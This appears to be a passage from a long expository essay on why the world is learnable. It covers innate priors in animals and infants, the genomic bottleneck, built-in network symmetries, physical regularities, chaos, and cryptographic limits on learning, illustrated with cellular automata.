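The philosopher W. V. Quine (1969) gave a minimal version of the argument in *Natural Kinds*, while discussing Goodman's emeralds. He considers an animal that has been rewarded for responding to a red circle. It will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle, so it must already treat the ellipse as more like the circle. If all things seemed equally alike, the animal could never form a habit, because it would have no way to tell which new cases resembled the old one. It therefore needs some standard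 of similarity before it can learn from experience, though experience can later change that standard.

Quine thought that natural selection explains why the innate standard fits nature well enough for simple predictions to succeed. He added that people revise it as they grow up, and that science eventually replaces it with standards of its own. His argument shows that something must be innate. Supporters of all four views can accept this, but they disagree about how much is innate.

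### What infants expect of objects

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that much more is built in. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024) proposes six systems of core knowledge, for places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. In her account, they work automatically and unconsciously from birth, and many other animals share them. Each system covers only very general properties. *Core Knowledge* (Spelke and Kinzler, 2007) gives three principles for objects: an object moves as a connected whole, it follows a continuous and unobstructed path, and it affects other objects only by touching them. These principles are overhypotheses because they apply to cars and grapes alike.

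Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, tested whether infants apply such principles to things they cannot see. Infants younger than about nine months do not search for hidden objects, and Jean Piaget had concluded from this that they do not think the objects still exist. The researchers suspected that young infants might instead be unable to combine the actions searching requires, so they measured looking.

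Twenty-one infants watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then stood a box behind it. In one event, the screen rose and hid the box, stopped against it at 120 degrees, and came back. In the other, it swung through the full 180 degrees, as if the box had vanished, and returned to reveal the box in the same place. (A one-way mirror let the experimenters switch the infants' view to an identical screen with nothing in its path.) The infants looked longer at the 180-degree movement, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance. If they had forgotten the box, they should have found the 120-degree movement more interesting, because it was new. Another 22 infants, who saw the box standing out of the screen's path, showed no overall preference.

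The experiment shows that infants have the expectation early, but five months is long enough to learn a lot. The nine-month-olds in Dewar and Xu's experiment formed an overhypothesis within minutes.

Spelke also points to odd limits on what infants know. Four-month-olds who see the two ends of a rod sticking out from behind a block treat them as one object if the ends move together. If the rod stays still, the infants seem to expect neither one rod nor two, even though the ends line up. Ten-month-olds who have watched a toy duck and a shoe emerge in turn from behind a screen show no surprise when the experimenter removes the screen to reveal only one of them, although they do notice that the two look different. A general-purpose learner should use any cue that predicts well, so these limits suggest specialised machinery, but they don't prove that infants inherit it.

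Stronger evidence comes from animals whose experience researchers can control. Eleanor Gibson and her colleagues built a "visual cliff", a platform with a small drop on one side and a large drop on the other, both covered by a sheet of glass that the animals could not see. Rats raised in the dark avoided the deep side the first time they saw it. Cats raised the same way walked on both sides at first, but began to avoid the deep side as their vision improved over the next few days. Experience cannot have taught the cats to avoid it, because the glass had held them every time. Spelke cites similar evidence about objects from newly hatched chicks.

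Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) object that Spelke treats core knowledge as simply a product of evolution and does not explain how it develops in each individual. Spelke does speculate that neural activity before birth might simulate solid objects moving about. In mouse fetuses that cannot yet see, activity that starts in the retinas already sends the brain patterns like those an animal sees as it moves forward. If she is right, the brain would learn about objects from examples that its own genes had helped to generate, much as TabPFN learned from artificial tables.

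### Language and the poverty of the stimulus

Noam Chomsky made a similar case for language with his argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Lasnik and Lidz (2016), in *The Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, summarise it as the claim that people's experience falls far short of determining what they know, so biology must be responsible for much of the rest.

*Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited* (Berwick et al., 2011), co-written by Chomsky, begins with honeybees. A forager tells its hive where food is by dancing at an angle that represents the food's direction relative to the sun. Experimenters let young bees forage only on a few sunny late afternoons, then let them out in the morning for the first time, under a heavily overcast sky. The bees found the food, and their dances correctly placed the hidden sun on the opposite side of the sky from where they had always seen it, a position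 they could not have learned from experience.

The standard example from English is the question "Can eagles that fly eat?" It means "Are eagles that fly able to eat?" It can't mean "Do eagles that can fly eat?", although that is also a sensible question. English speakers know this without being taught.

Knowlton (2023), in *The poverty of the stimulus in the animal kingdom (humans included)*, lists three candidate rules that could explain the pair to a child who hears "Eagles can fly" and "Can eagles fly?": move the auxiliary that follows the whole subject, move the first auxiliary in the sentence, or move the first "prime-numbered" auxiliary. (The third rule fits if it refers to word positions, because "can" is the second word in "Eagles can fly".) Only the first rule gives the longer question "Can eagles that fly eat?" its correct meaning and no other. The "first auxiliary" rule could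 form this question from either "Eagles that fly can eat" or "Eagles that can fly eat", so it would have both meanings.

Berwick and colleagues stress that the constraint holds even when it produces nonsense. Speakers hear "Was the hiker who lost kept walking in circles?" as an odd question about whether someone kept a losing hiker walking, and can't hear it as the more sensible question about a hiker who was lost. The constraints also differ between sentences that look alike. In "Darcy is easy to please", other people please Darcy, while in "Darcy is eager to please", Darcy pleases other people.

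Berwick and colleagues divide the influences on language into innate factors specific to language, innate factors that serve other purposes too, outside stimuli, and natural laws such as those that make dividing cells round. They argue that the first group is indispensable, but they see the aim of the argument as finding out what the child contributes and then explaining it with as few assumptions specific to language as possible.

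Pullum and Scholz (2002) examined four cases, two of them famous, and concluded that linguists had not met the burden of proof in any of them. Other critics have built general-purpose learners that come to prefer grammars with nested phrases. Berwick and colleagues reply that a learner must also pair each string of words with the right meanings and no others, which these models do not do.

Mitchell's argument about labelling already shows that children need some bias. The eagle example shows that this bias must favour rules about phrases over rules about word order. It is harder to show that the bias must also be specific to language, because a general preference for nested structure could have the same effect.

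### Evolution as a slow learner

If learners inherit their priors, some process must have fitted those priors to the world. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) describes two nested processes. In the outer one, evolution adjusts the genome over many generations, with the number of offspring as the reward. In the inner one, each animal adjusts its own brain during its lifetime. Together they are a form of meta-learning that draws its data from the lives of many animals.

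Zador's main evidence is how soon after birth animals can do things. A colt walks within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and complexity, and young mice raised by foster mothers of another species dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Children have more time to learn, but one image system that Zador mentions was trained on more than ten million questions with answers. A child would have to ask a question about every three seconds, day and night, to get through that many in her first year.

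A species that inherits a skill has an advantage over one that must learn it. If one species reaches 98% of its adult performance at birth, and an otherwise identical competitor starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up, more of the first species will survive to breed. But evolution is too slow to track facts that change within a lifetime. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are. Similarly, young rats form maps of their surroundings the first time they explore outside the nest, which suggests that the ability to make maps is innate, while the maps themselves depend on experience.

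Evolution also offers a way around the problem of traps. An animal can't learn from a fatal fall, but animals that avoid cliffs are more likely to leave descendants, so a species can evolve a prior against approaching them. The rats on Gibson's platform had such a prior, which no rat could safely have acquired from its own experience.

### Six billion bits

A genome can pass on only a limited amount of information. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each base pair has four possible values and so takes 2 bits to record, which means the genome holds at most about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes.

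Zador estimates that the brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with at least 1,000 connections (synapses), or about 10¹⁴ connections in total. Specifying which neuron a connection leads to takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. A full list would therefore need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Even one bit per connection would take about 17,000 times the genome's capacity.

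The limit does not affect every animal. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table marking which pairs connect takes 302 × 302, or about 91,000, bits. Its genome can hold about 200 million bits, so a worm could inherit its complete wiring diagram. The human genome is too small for this, so people can inherit only rules for wiring and learning. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024) likewise infers that the genome must hold wiring instructions in compressed form.

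Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and suspects that it helps. It forces evolution to find short rules that apply in many places, and such rules are more likely to suit new situations. He notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of the human one, so human genomes could have been much larger. (A larger genome need not hold more wiring instructions, however.)

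The human genome is too small to specify most of the detail in a brain, which must come from repeated rules, chance or experience, so nobody can inherit anything like a complete set of adult knowledge. But the genome's 6 billion bits are more than enough to encode an elaborate prior, and a short rule can have far-reaching effects.

### Squeezing a network through a small genome

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues tested how much ability fits through such a bottleneck. They gave every unit in a large neural network a binary label. A much smaller network, standing in for the genome, took the labels of two units and produced the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network on a task for a few steps, trained the small one to reproduce its connection strengths, rebuilt the large network from the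 small one, and repeated the cycle. They then tested the rebuilt network before training it further.

| Task | Compression | Correct at "birth" | Correct after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A network with random weights gets about 10% right on both tasks. In the first row, about 2,000 numbers generated a network of about 600,000 weights. On the video game BeamRider, the rebuilt network played nearly as well as the trained one at about 3,500-fold compression. This is far below the human brain's factor of 600,000. But the smallest genome the method needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of units, so larger networks could allow much greater compression.

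Inheriting an ability does not necessarily make a network better at learning. The compressed photograph networks started at a higher level but improved no faster than ordinary networks do from the same level. Networks that inherited the ability to read digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than networks that started with random weights, as if they first had to unlearn the digits.

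The results were better when the researchers moved from CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers. The small genome passed on as much useful knowledge as a direct copy of all the weights, which has 92 times as many numbers. When they transferred only the first layer, which responds to simple visual features, the network reached 50% accuracy after about 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch. An inherited bias therefore helped when it concerned what the tasks shared.

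Experiments with a simulated cheetah provide some evidence that compression favours general solutions. Without compression, the cheetah often learned to move by tumbling or sliding on its back. With only about fivefold compression, it ran normally and adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not biologically realistic, because each generation passes on what it has learned, as in Lamarck's theory of inheritance.

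### Building a symmetry into a network

Engineers can build in a bias more directly, and convolution is the standard example. A convolutional layer slides one small set of weights, called a filter, across its whole input. One filter that detects edges subtracts from each pixel the pixel on its left. It turns the row 0, 0, 5, 5, 0, 0 into 0, 0, 5, 0, −5, 0. If we shift the row one place to the right, to 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 0, the output also shifts one place to the right, to 0, 0, 0, 5, 0, −5.

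This property, called equivariance, means that f(T(x)) = T(f(x)) for a layer f and a transformation T. Transforming the input and then applying the layer gives the same result as applying the layer and then transforming its output. At the borders of a picture this holds only approximately, because a shift can push pixels out of view. A convolutional network can learn from an edge in one corner and recognise edges everywhere, whereas a network without equivariance might have to learn what an edge looks like separately at every position.

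Suppose a neural network layer turns a 28-by-28-pixel image into another of the same size. If every output depends on every input through its own weight, the layer has 784 × 784, or 614,656, weights. If each output depends only on the 3-by-3 patch around it, about 7,000 remain. If all the patches also share the same weights, there are just 9. The first reduction relies on the assumption that nearby pixels matter most, and the second on the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

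Zador sees convolution as the kind of constraint one would expect evolution to discover. Other designs build in other symmetries. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio, 2020) lists recurrent networks and attention among them. Recurrent networks apply the same operation at every time step. Attention, the central mechanism in transformers, by itself treats its inputs as an unordered set.

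If a network has a built-in symmetry that doesn't hold for its task, more data cannot correct the resulting errors. For example, a network that must give the same answer however a digit is rotated can never tell a 6 from a 9. Engineers who are less sure of a symmetry can instead train an ordinary network on transformed copies of its examples, which pushes the network toward the symmetry without enforcing it.

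### Biases for reasoning

Goyal and Bengio think that a few principles, and not an encyclopaedic list of tricks, could explain human and animal intelligence. They propose six more biases, drawn mainly from conscious human thought:

- Knowledge should concern high-level variables, such as objects and their properties, that play a causal role.
- When the environment changes, the learner should suspect an intervention that has altered only a few of these variables.
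- Rules should apply to any suitable object, as a function in a computer program applies to any suitable input.
- Each rule should involve only a few variables.
- Explanations should use short causal chains, even between events that are far apart in time.
- Goals and context should influence how the system processes its input at every level.

Goyal and Bengio expect a bias toward representing knowledge in separate pieces to help most when conditions differ from those in training and new examples are scarce. For example, a driver who represents each road separately can respond to a closure on her usual route home by changing one fact and using the rest to plan another route. If she had learned the whole journey as a single habit, she would have to learn a new one.

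Goyal and Bengio also describe priors as "training data in disguise" that enough real data can replace. Even a good prior may therefore offer little advantage on a very large data set. This is a considerable concession, because the need for built-in structure then depends on how much data a learner can get. They add that nobody yet knows how best to combine their proposed biases in one system.

### The regularity they all rely on

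Evolution itself works only if what helped earlier generations continues to help, because that is what a genome passes on. Brains repeat actions that have paid off. Transformers adjust their weights to fit past text and then apply those weights to new text. Solomonoff's prior favours laws that stay the same, because a program can state such a law once and apply it at every step, while a law that changes on a certain date usually needs extra bits for the date and the replacement. All four therefore depend on the laws of physics not changing over time. This stability is contingent, since one can imagine universes in which gravity fluctuates unpredictably from second to second.

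On this account, even the universal prior is not fully universal, because it reflects the regular world that human minds evolved to suit. Those minds noticed that simple theories worked, and Solomonoff then expressed their preference for simplicity mathematically. Like Muhlstein's account of inherited priors, this plausibly explains where the bias came from but does not solve Hume's problem of justifying induction. Constant laws also explain only why learning from the past is possible. More specific facts are needed to explain why a learner should expect solid objects or nested phrases.

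### Useful priors and true ones

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman objects that evolution selects for priors that help animals reproduce, whether or not they are true. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, which he wrote with colleagues, presents a theorem comparing two strategies. One estimates the state of the world and acts on the estimate, and the other considers only the expected payoff. The second does consistently better, by an amount that depends on how many different perceptions the animal can have.

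For example, suppose that the amount of water in a territory is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and that an animal thrives only if the amount is between 25 and 75. The animal must choose between two territories and has only two possible perceptions. If these are "below 50" and "above 50", the animal chooses a good territory only half the time, because territories in each group are equally likely to be good or bad. If they are "between 25 and 75" and "outside that range", it fails only when both territories are bad, so it succeeds three times in four. The second pair of perceptions groups drought with flood, which are opposite conditions but equally bad for the animal.

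Hoffman compares perception to the icons on a computer screen, which help people use the machine because they hide how it works. He suggests that even space and time may belong to this interface rather than to reality.

The example does not support such a strong claim, because the animal's perceptions still carry accurate information about the water, though only the information that matters to it. Comments collected by Leiter Reports (2019) point out that philosophers had already described inaccurate perceptions that would be useful. In Christopher Peacocke's 1993 example, an animal perceives a predator 30 feet away as 20 feet away, and survives more often because it flees sooner. But this error helps only if the animal's perception still tracks distance.

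The case for distortion also weakens when an animal has several needs. Suppose it sometimes needs a territory with more than 50 units of water, perhaps to raise young. The table shows how often it then ends up in a suitable territory.

| What the animal can perceive | When it needs 25 to 75 | When it needs more than 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Below or above 50 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Inside or outside 25 to 75 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
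| Which quarter of the scale | 3/4 | 3/4 |

The last animal needs four possible perceptions while the others need two, but selection for both needs has pushed it towards perceiving the actual amount. An animal with many changing goals has even more reason to perceive the world in terms that do not depend on any one goal.

Hoffman's objection does little to weaken the claim that evolution supplies well-fitted biases, because an environment counts as learnable if the learner performs well in it, whatever the learner believes. But it does make it harder to infer facts about reality from innate assumptions, because selection tested those assumptions only on the tasks, places and scales that affected ancestors' survival. Quine's account allows for this, since he expected scientists to move away from the animal sense of similarity and group things by their theories instead.

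## Which regularities of the physical world make it learnable

A bias helps only if the environment has regularities that match it, whether the bias comes from evolution, engineers or experience. All four views therefore need an account of which regularities in the physical world a learner can use.

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) point out in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* that there are 256 to the power 1,000,000 possible images with a million pixels in 256 shades of grey. An arbitrary rule for telling cats from dogs would need a separate probability for each image, which is far more probabilities than there are atoms in the universe (about 10⁷⁸). Yet networks with thousands or millions of weights classify such images well. The rules people care about must therefore be a tiny fraction of the possible ones, and Lin and colleagues look to physics for an explanation. *DNNs,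 Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) interprets their argument as a claim about the world as well as about networks, but calls it more interesting to ask how networks find the few functions that work.

### Laws that hold everywhere

Besides staying constant over time, the laws of physics seem to be the same everywhere, so a chemist in Osaka can rely on a melting point measured in Leeds. If laws varied from place to place, a learner would need new data wherever it went.

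Even if physical laws never change, a learner's future cases may not resemble its past ones. Someone who has only seen water between 5°C and 30°C has never seen it freeze, although the same laws govern water at every temperature. The standard guarantees of learning theory avoid this problem by assuming that test cases come from the same source as the training cases. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) calls this assumption the theory's most serious drawback. The assumption suits a student who prepares for an exam by solving last year's problems, but not a scientist like Einstein who predicts phenomena unlike any yet observed.

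### Few interactions, mostly between neighbours

Suppose a microphone records the air pressure at 1,000 moments, and we want to describe how probable each possible recording is. Lin and colleagues take the negative logarithm of the probability, which corresponds to energy in physics, and write it as a sum of terms. A first-order term depends on one reading, a second-order term on the product of two, and so on. With no limit on the order, the sum can have infinitely many terms. If no term goes above second order, the description needs 501,501 numbers. If, in addition, only neighbouring readings interact, it needs a few thousand. If the interactions are also the same throughout the recording, it needs three.

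These reductions rely on low-order interactions, locality and symmetry, and fundamental physics has all three. The standard model of particle physics has no terms above fourth order, and the equations for fluids and electromagnetism also have only low-order terms. Objects directly affect only what is next to them. Lin and colleagues give several reasons why low orders should also be common in everyday data. For example, the sum of many small independent influences tends to follow a bell curve, which needs only first- and second-order terms.

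Some simple systems lack this property. One example is a lamp that lights up when an odd number of 100 switches are on. If each switch is on or off at random, knowing the positions of any 99 doesn't help predict whether the lamp is lit, so a learner that looks for the influence of single switches, pairs or triples will find none.

A learner can also lose the benefit of simple laws when it observes only some of a system's variables. Lin and colleagues point out that if we discard some of the variables in data from a very simple system, the distribution of the rest is usually complicated. They conclude that low order and locality have to be checked separately for each application.

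### Hierarchy and a function of 396 bits

The physical world is also hierarchical. Particles form atoms, atoms form molecules, and molecules form cells. Many processes unfold in stages too. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, about ten cosmological parameters determine how matter clumped in the early universe, which determines the pattern of ancient radiation that reaches a satellite. The satellite's instruments add noise and record about 10¹² numbers. Lin and colleagues prove that a learner can work backward through such stages one at a time without losing any information the data contain about the parameters.

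This favours networks with many layers. A network with a single hidden layer needs at least 2²⁰ units, or about a million, to multiply twenty numbers. A deeper network can multiply them in pairs, which takes 19 multiplications of about four units each, or about 76 units in all.

Tomaso Poggio and his collaborators have turned this kind of structure into a general theory. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call a function compositionally sparse if it can be built from a modest number of steps that each depend on only a few variables. ("Modest" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of inputs.)

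An arbitrary yes-or-no function of 100 binary inputs needs a table with a one-bit entry for every combination of inputs, which is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, entries. A function needs far fewer bits if it combines its inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, in a fixed binary tree. Each step replaces two binary values with one, so it takes 99 steps to get from 100 values to one. Each step needs a four-bit table, with one bit for each possible pair of input values, so the whole function takes 99 × 4, or 396, bits. If the learner doesn't know which inputs go together, describing the tree takes about 600 more bits.

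The tree structure reduces the data needed as well as the memory. There are at most 2³⁹⁶ such functions for a given tree, so by a standard bound, about 28,000 random examples give 95% confidence that any of these functions that fits every example has an error rate below 1%. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and Fiorito, 2026) derives error bounds for deep networks on a broad range of sparse compositional functions, including binary trees, and these bounds also avoid exponential growth with the number of inputs.

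Danhofer and colleagues prove that every function a computer can calculate efficiently is compositionally sparse. This is because a computer's circuits consist of gates with only a few inputs each, so any efficient calculation is already a modest number of small steps. They conclude that deep networks can represent every efficiently computable function without becoming impractically large.

The theorem covers too many functions to explain learnability by itself. Encryption is an efficient calculation, so it is also compositionally sparse, but nobody expects a network to learn a good cipher from examples. Danhofer and colleagues acknowledge that a network can represent a compositionally sparse function but can't necessarily learn it. In the binary tree, 28,000 examples may be enough to identify a good set of tables, but the learner still has to find it among 2³⁹⁶ possibilities.

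Seeing the intermediate results makes the search easy. If the learner sees the two inputs and the output of every step, it only has to fill in 99 tables of four entries. If all four input pairs are equally common at each step, 40 examples will fill every table with probability above 99%. Danhofer and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why language models learn to reason. People often write down the steps of an argument as well as its conclusion, so text contains many intermediate results.

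Without such help, training can miss a well-organised solution even when one exists. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examines small networks that draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple. People had bred the original networks by repeatedly choosing the pictures they liked, and separate parts of these networks controlled meaningful features of the picture. Ordinary training can produce nearly the same picture, but usually without this separation. The researchers recovered some of the original organisation by removing units that duplicated one another, but only near a particular number of layers, which differed from picture to picture. These networks are tiny, and the researchers used another AI model to judge whether each altered picture was still recognisable, so the result may not carry over to large systems.

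### What photographs have in common

Natural images show several of these regularities together. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness because they usually belong to the same surface. Abrupt changes in brightness tend to line up into edges because objects have continuous outlines.

In 1987 the vision scientist David Field found that in natural scenes, patterns twice as fine have roughly half the contrast. An enlarged part of a photograph therefore has much the same statistics as the whole, as one might expect if objects can appear at any distance from the camera. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and Field trained a program to represent small patches of natural images using as few active elements as possible. It learned short edges at various angles, similar to the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to, and so acquired from the images a bias that engineers often build in.

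Danhofer and colleagues argue that convolutional networks do well on images because each unit takes input from a small patch, not because the network processes every position the same way.

The regularities account for only part of what an image contains. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of the information in several data sets a model with limited computing power could learn as reusable structure. In a large collection of small photographs, over 99% of the information was random detail, such as exact pixel values. Web text had the most learnable structure, followed by records of chess games.

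### Hassabis's conjecture

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, conjectured in his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), that a classical learning algorithm can efficiently discover and model "any pattern that can be generated or found in nature". "Classical" here means that the algorithm runs on an ordinary computer, not a quantum one.

Hassabis's main evidence is protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and a typical chain could take about 10³⁰⁰ shapes. Trying them all would take longer than the age of the universe, yet proteins fold within milliseconds. He infers that the energies of the possible shapes must form a landscape that guides the chain to the right one. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned enough about this landscape from roughly 170,000 known structures to predict new ones to within the width of an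 atom.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis explained why he expects other natural systems to be learnable. Whatever we find in nature has survived some process of selection, which he calls "survival of the stablest". Evolution shapes living things, weathering shapes mountains, and the planets' orbits have lasted for billions of years. He argues that the systems this process leaves are not random, so they have a structure that a neural network could learn and use to narrow its search.

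Hassabis allows for exceptions. Factoring large numbers may have no pattern to learn, in which case a learner could only try the possibilities one by one or use a quantum computer. Chaotic systems could also be difficult. He puts cellular automata, in which simple rules produce complicated patterns, "right on the boundary". *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) makes the milder suggestion that perhaps most natural systems can be simulated or learned.

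The protein example only partly supports Hassabis. It shows that physics can find the folded shape quickly, but a process that runs quickly can still be very hard to learn from its results. A laptop can encrypt a message in a fraction of a second, for example, yet the encryption is very hard to learn from its output. *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes a similar argument on the grounds that evolution's success with proteins does not imply a simple, learnable rule linking sequence to shape. AlphaFold's success is better evidence because it shows that a learner did find such a rule. But AlphaFold trained largely on proteins that evolution had selected, and a protein that does not fold reliably is usually of little use to an organism. This selection fits Hassabis's explanation, but it also means the evidence comes from the kind of system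 where his explanation is most plausible.

### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. An example is repeatedly doubling a number between 0 and 1 and dropping the whole-number part each time. Two starting points that differ by 0.0001 are about 0.1 apart after ten steps, and soon afterwards their positions are unrelated. If we know the starting point to 30 binary digits, we can forecast about 30 steps. Each further step requires another digit, so measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only about ten steps.

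No bias can remove this limit. If a learner can't tell two starting points apart, it must make the same forecast for both, and after enough steps that forecast will be wrong for at least one of them. This is true even if the learner knows the rule perfectly, because it lacks information about the starting point.

The learner can still predict the system's long-run behaviour. From almost any starting point, the doubling rule gives a number below 1/2 half of the time. Finzi and colleagues make the same distinction for the Lorenz equations, a simple chaotic model that grew out of weather research. A learner cannot predict the system's exact state far ahead, but it can learn how often the system visits each region. Similarly, forecasters can't say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next April, but they know how often it rains there in April.

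Chaos can also make a stable system unpredictable over long periods. Hassabis gives the planets as an example of something that has lasted, but in 1989 the astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that the orbits of the inner planets are chaotic, with errors growing about tenfold every ten million years. At that rate, an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today grows in a hundred million years to 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The Earth will very probably still have a similar orbit then, but nobody can calculate where it will be along that orbit.

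### Short programs that nobody can learn

A learner lacks information about a chaotic system, but it may have all the information it needs about a cryptographic one and still fail, because finding the pattern takes too much computation.

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short secret key into a long sequence of 0s and 1s. If the generator is good, no feasible method can distinguish the sequence from coin tosses or predict the next symbol noticeably better than chance. Suppose that the program and its 256-bit key together take 10,000 bits, and that it outputs a billion symbols. Solomonoff's ideal learner would have a total loss of at most about 10,000 bits, because a program of that length generates the sequence. Finzi and colleagues prove that a learner with realistic limits on computation does almost no better than guessing, so its loss is close to a billion bits. Trying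 every key at a billion billion keys a second would take about 10⁵⁹ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

A short description does not make an environment learnable. A preference for simplicity is therefore not enough, because a learner can have exactly the right preference and still never find the simple hypothesis. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) distinguishes whether a short description exists from whether anyone can find it efficiently.

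In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994), Kearns and Valiant made the connection precise by treating an eavesdropper as a learner. In public-key cryptography, Alice publishes a method for encrypting messages to her and keeps the method for decrypting them secret. In a toy version of RSA, she multiplies 3 by 11 and publishes the product, 33, with the exponent 3. To send her the number 4, Bob cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. Alice knows the factors of 33, so she can work out that the decrypting exponent is 7. She raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4.

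Eve, the eavesdropper, can encrypt as many numbers as she likes, and each encrypted number paired with its original is a labelled example of decryption. She could list all the cases if the modulus were 33, but with one hundreds of digits long she would have to generalise. If she could learn the rule efficiently from examples, she could read Alice's messages. The rule is simple, as Alice's short calculation shows. So if the code is secure, there are simple rules that no feasible learner can learn from any feasible number of examples.

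Kearns and Valiant used this idea to look for the simplest rules that are hard to learn. They proved that an efficient method for learning logical formulas, simple machines with finitely many states, or a basic kind of neural network could be used to break RSA. This holds however the learner represents its hypotheses, and even if its predictions are only slightly better than guessing. The result concerns the hardest cases in each class. Danhofer and colleagues stress that many narrower classes are easy to learn, including some functions whose simple parts provide clues to the more complicated parts.

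These results depend on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse for typical inputs. Most cryptographers believe that such functions exist, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also show that P does not equal NP (roughly, that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are not easy to solve). Hassabis himself suspects this is true. Nobody yet has a viable approach to proving it, according to the Computational Complexity blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026).

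*On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) explains that Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin showed that one-way functions exist exactly when universal extrapolation is infeasible. Universal extrapolation is the ability to continue the output of every efficient program after seeing how it begins. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) describes a related result by Hirahara and Nanashima: under assumptions that include the absence of one-way functions, a learner can efficiently learn sequences from any process that runs within a time limit. A practical version of Solomonoff's method and secure cryptography therefore cannot both exist.

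A function can be hard to reverse even if nobody designed it, so ciphers may still be relevant to Hassabis's conjecture about nature even though they are man-made. It is not known whether natural processes often scramble information in this way, but cellular automata suggest that very simple laws might be enough.

### Three rules of eight bits

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. These three values have eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify the whole rule. The rule is constant over time, the same for every cell, local, and limited to three inputs, so it has the regularities that Lin and colleagues found in physics.

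Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead. They separated what the models could learn from what stayed unpredictable. To do this, they looked for the program that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the program and the remaining surprises, among programs that run within a time limit. They call the length of this program the data's epiplexity, which measures learnable structure, and they call the expected length of the remaining surprises time-bounded entropy. In practice they estimated both from how the models trained. The results differed greatly between rules:

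| Rule | Learnable structure | Unpredictable remainder | Progress in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Low | Low | Quickly learned all there was to learn |
| 30 | Almost none | Very high | None |
| 54 | High | Medium | Kept improving with more computation |

Locality, symmetry, constant laws and a short description are therefore not enough to make an environment learnable, at least for these models. However, a program that knows rule 30 can compute the answer with 3,072 look-ups (64 × 48). The models failed because they saw only the first and last rows and had to get from the first to the last without the steps in between. Hassabis suggests that a computer could model most cellular automata by simulating them forwards. This is true if the computer has the rule, but his conjecture also requires the learner to discover it. An observer who sees two consecutive rows can easily discover the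 rule, because each cell in the second row reveals one entry of the eight-entry table.

In another experiment, the researchers ran rule 30 for only four steps on 32 cells and hid some of the starting values. The computation needed to learn the task grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as if the model had to try every possible combination of their values. Learners rarely observe everything in the physical world either, and this may affect what they can learn as much as the simplicity of physical laws does.

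### In the world or in the observer

The regularities a learner finds depend partly on the learner. Finzi and colleagues found that, for the cellular automaton rule 54, models with limited computing power learned to recognise moving patterns and what happens when they collide, much as a physicist might describe particles. Above a certain amount of computation, simulating the rule step by step worked better. The amount of structure in the best model then fell sharply, because a model that could run the rule itself didn't need the moving patterns, even though they were still present.

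Lin and colleagues note that high-order interactions tend to become negligible if we observe only large-scale quantities. We can describe the air in a room by its temperature and pressure because our instruments average over many molecules. An observer that tracked every molecule would need a far longer description. People also produce much of the data that AI systems learn from, and Lin and colleagues expect drawings, text and music to resemble the natural patterns that inspired them. Text has the added advantage that people write it for others to understand.

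Observers choose which quantities to track, but it is a fact about the world that some of those quantities have simple laws of their own. If the world were mostly patternless and we noticed only the exceptions, our noticing them would not explain why they continue. Suppose that 1,024 people each toss a coin ten times. On average one of them gets ten heads, and an observer who looked only at that person might think the coin always lands heads up, but the next ten tosses would average five heads. By contrast, people picked out temperature and pressure centuries ago, and the laws relating them have kept working for gases that nobody had tested at the time.

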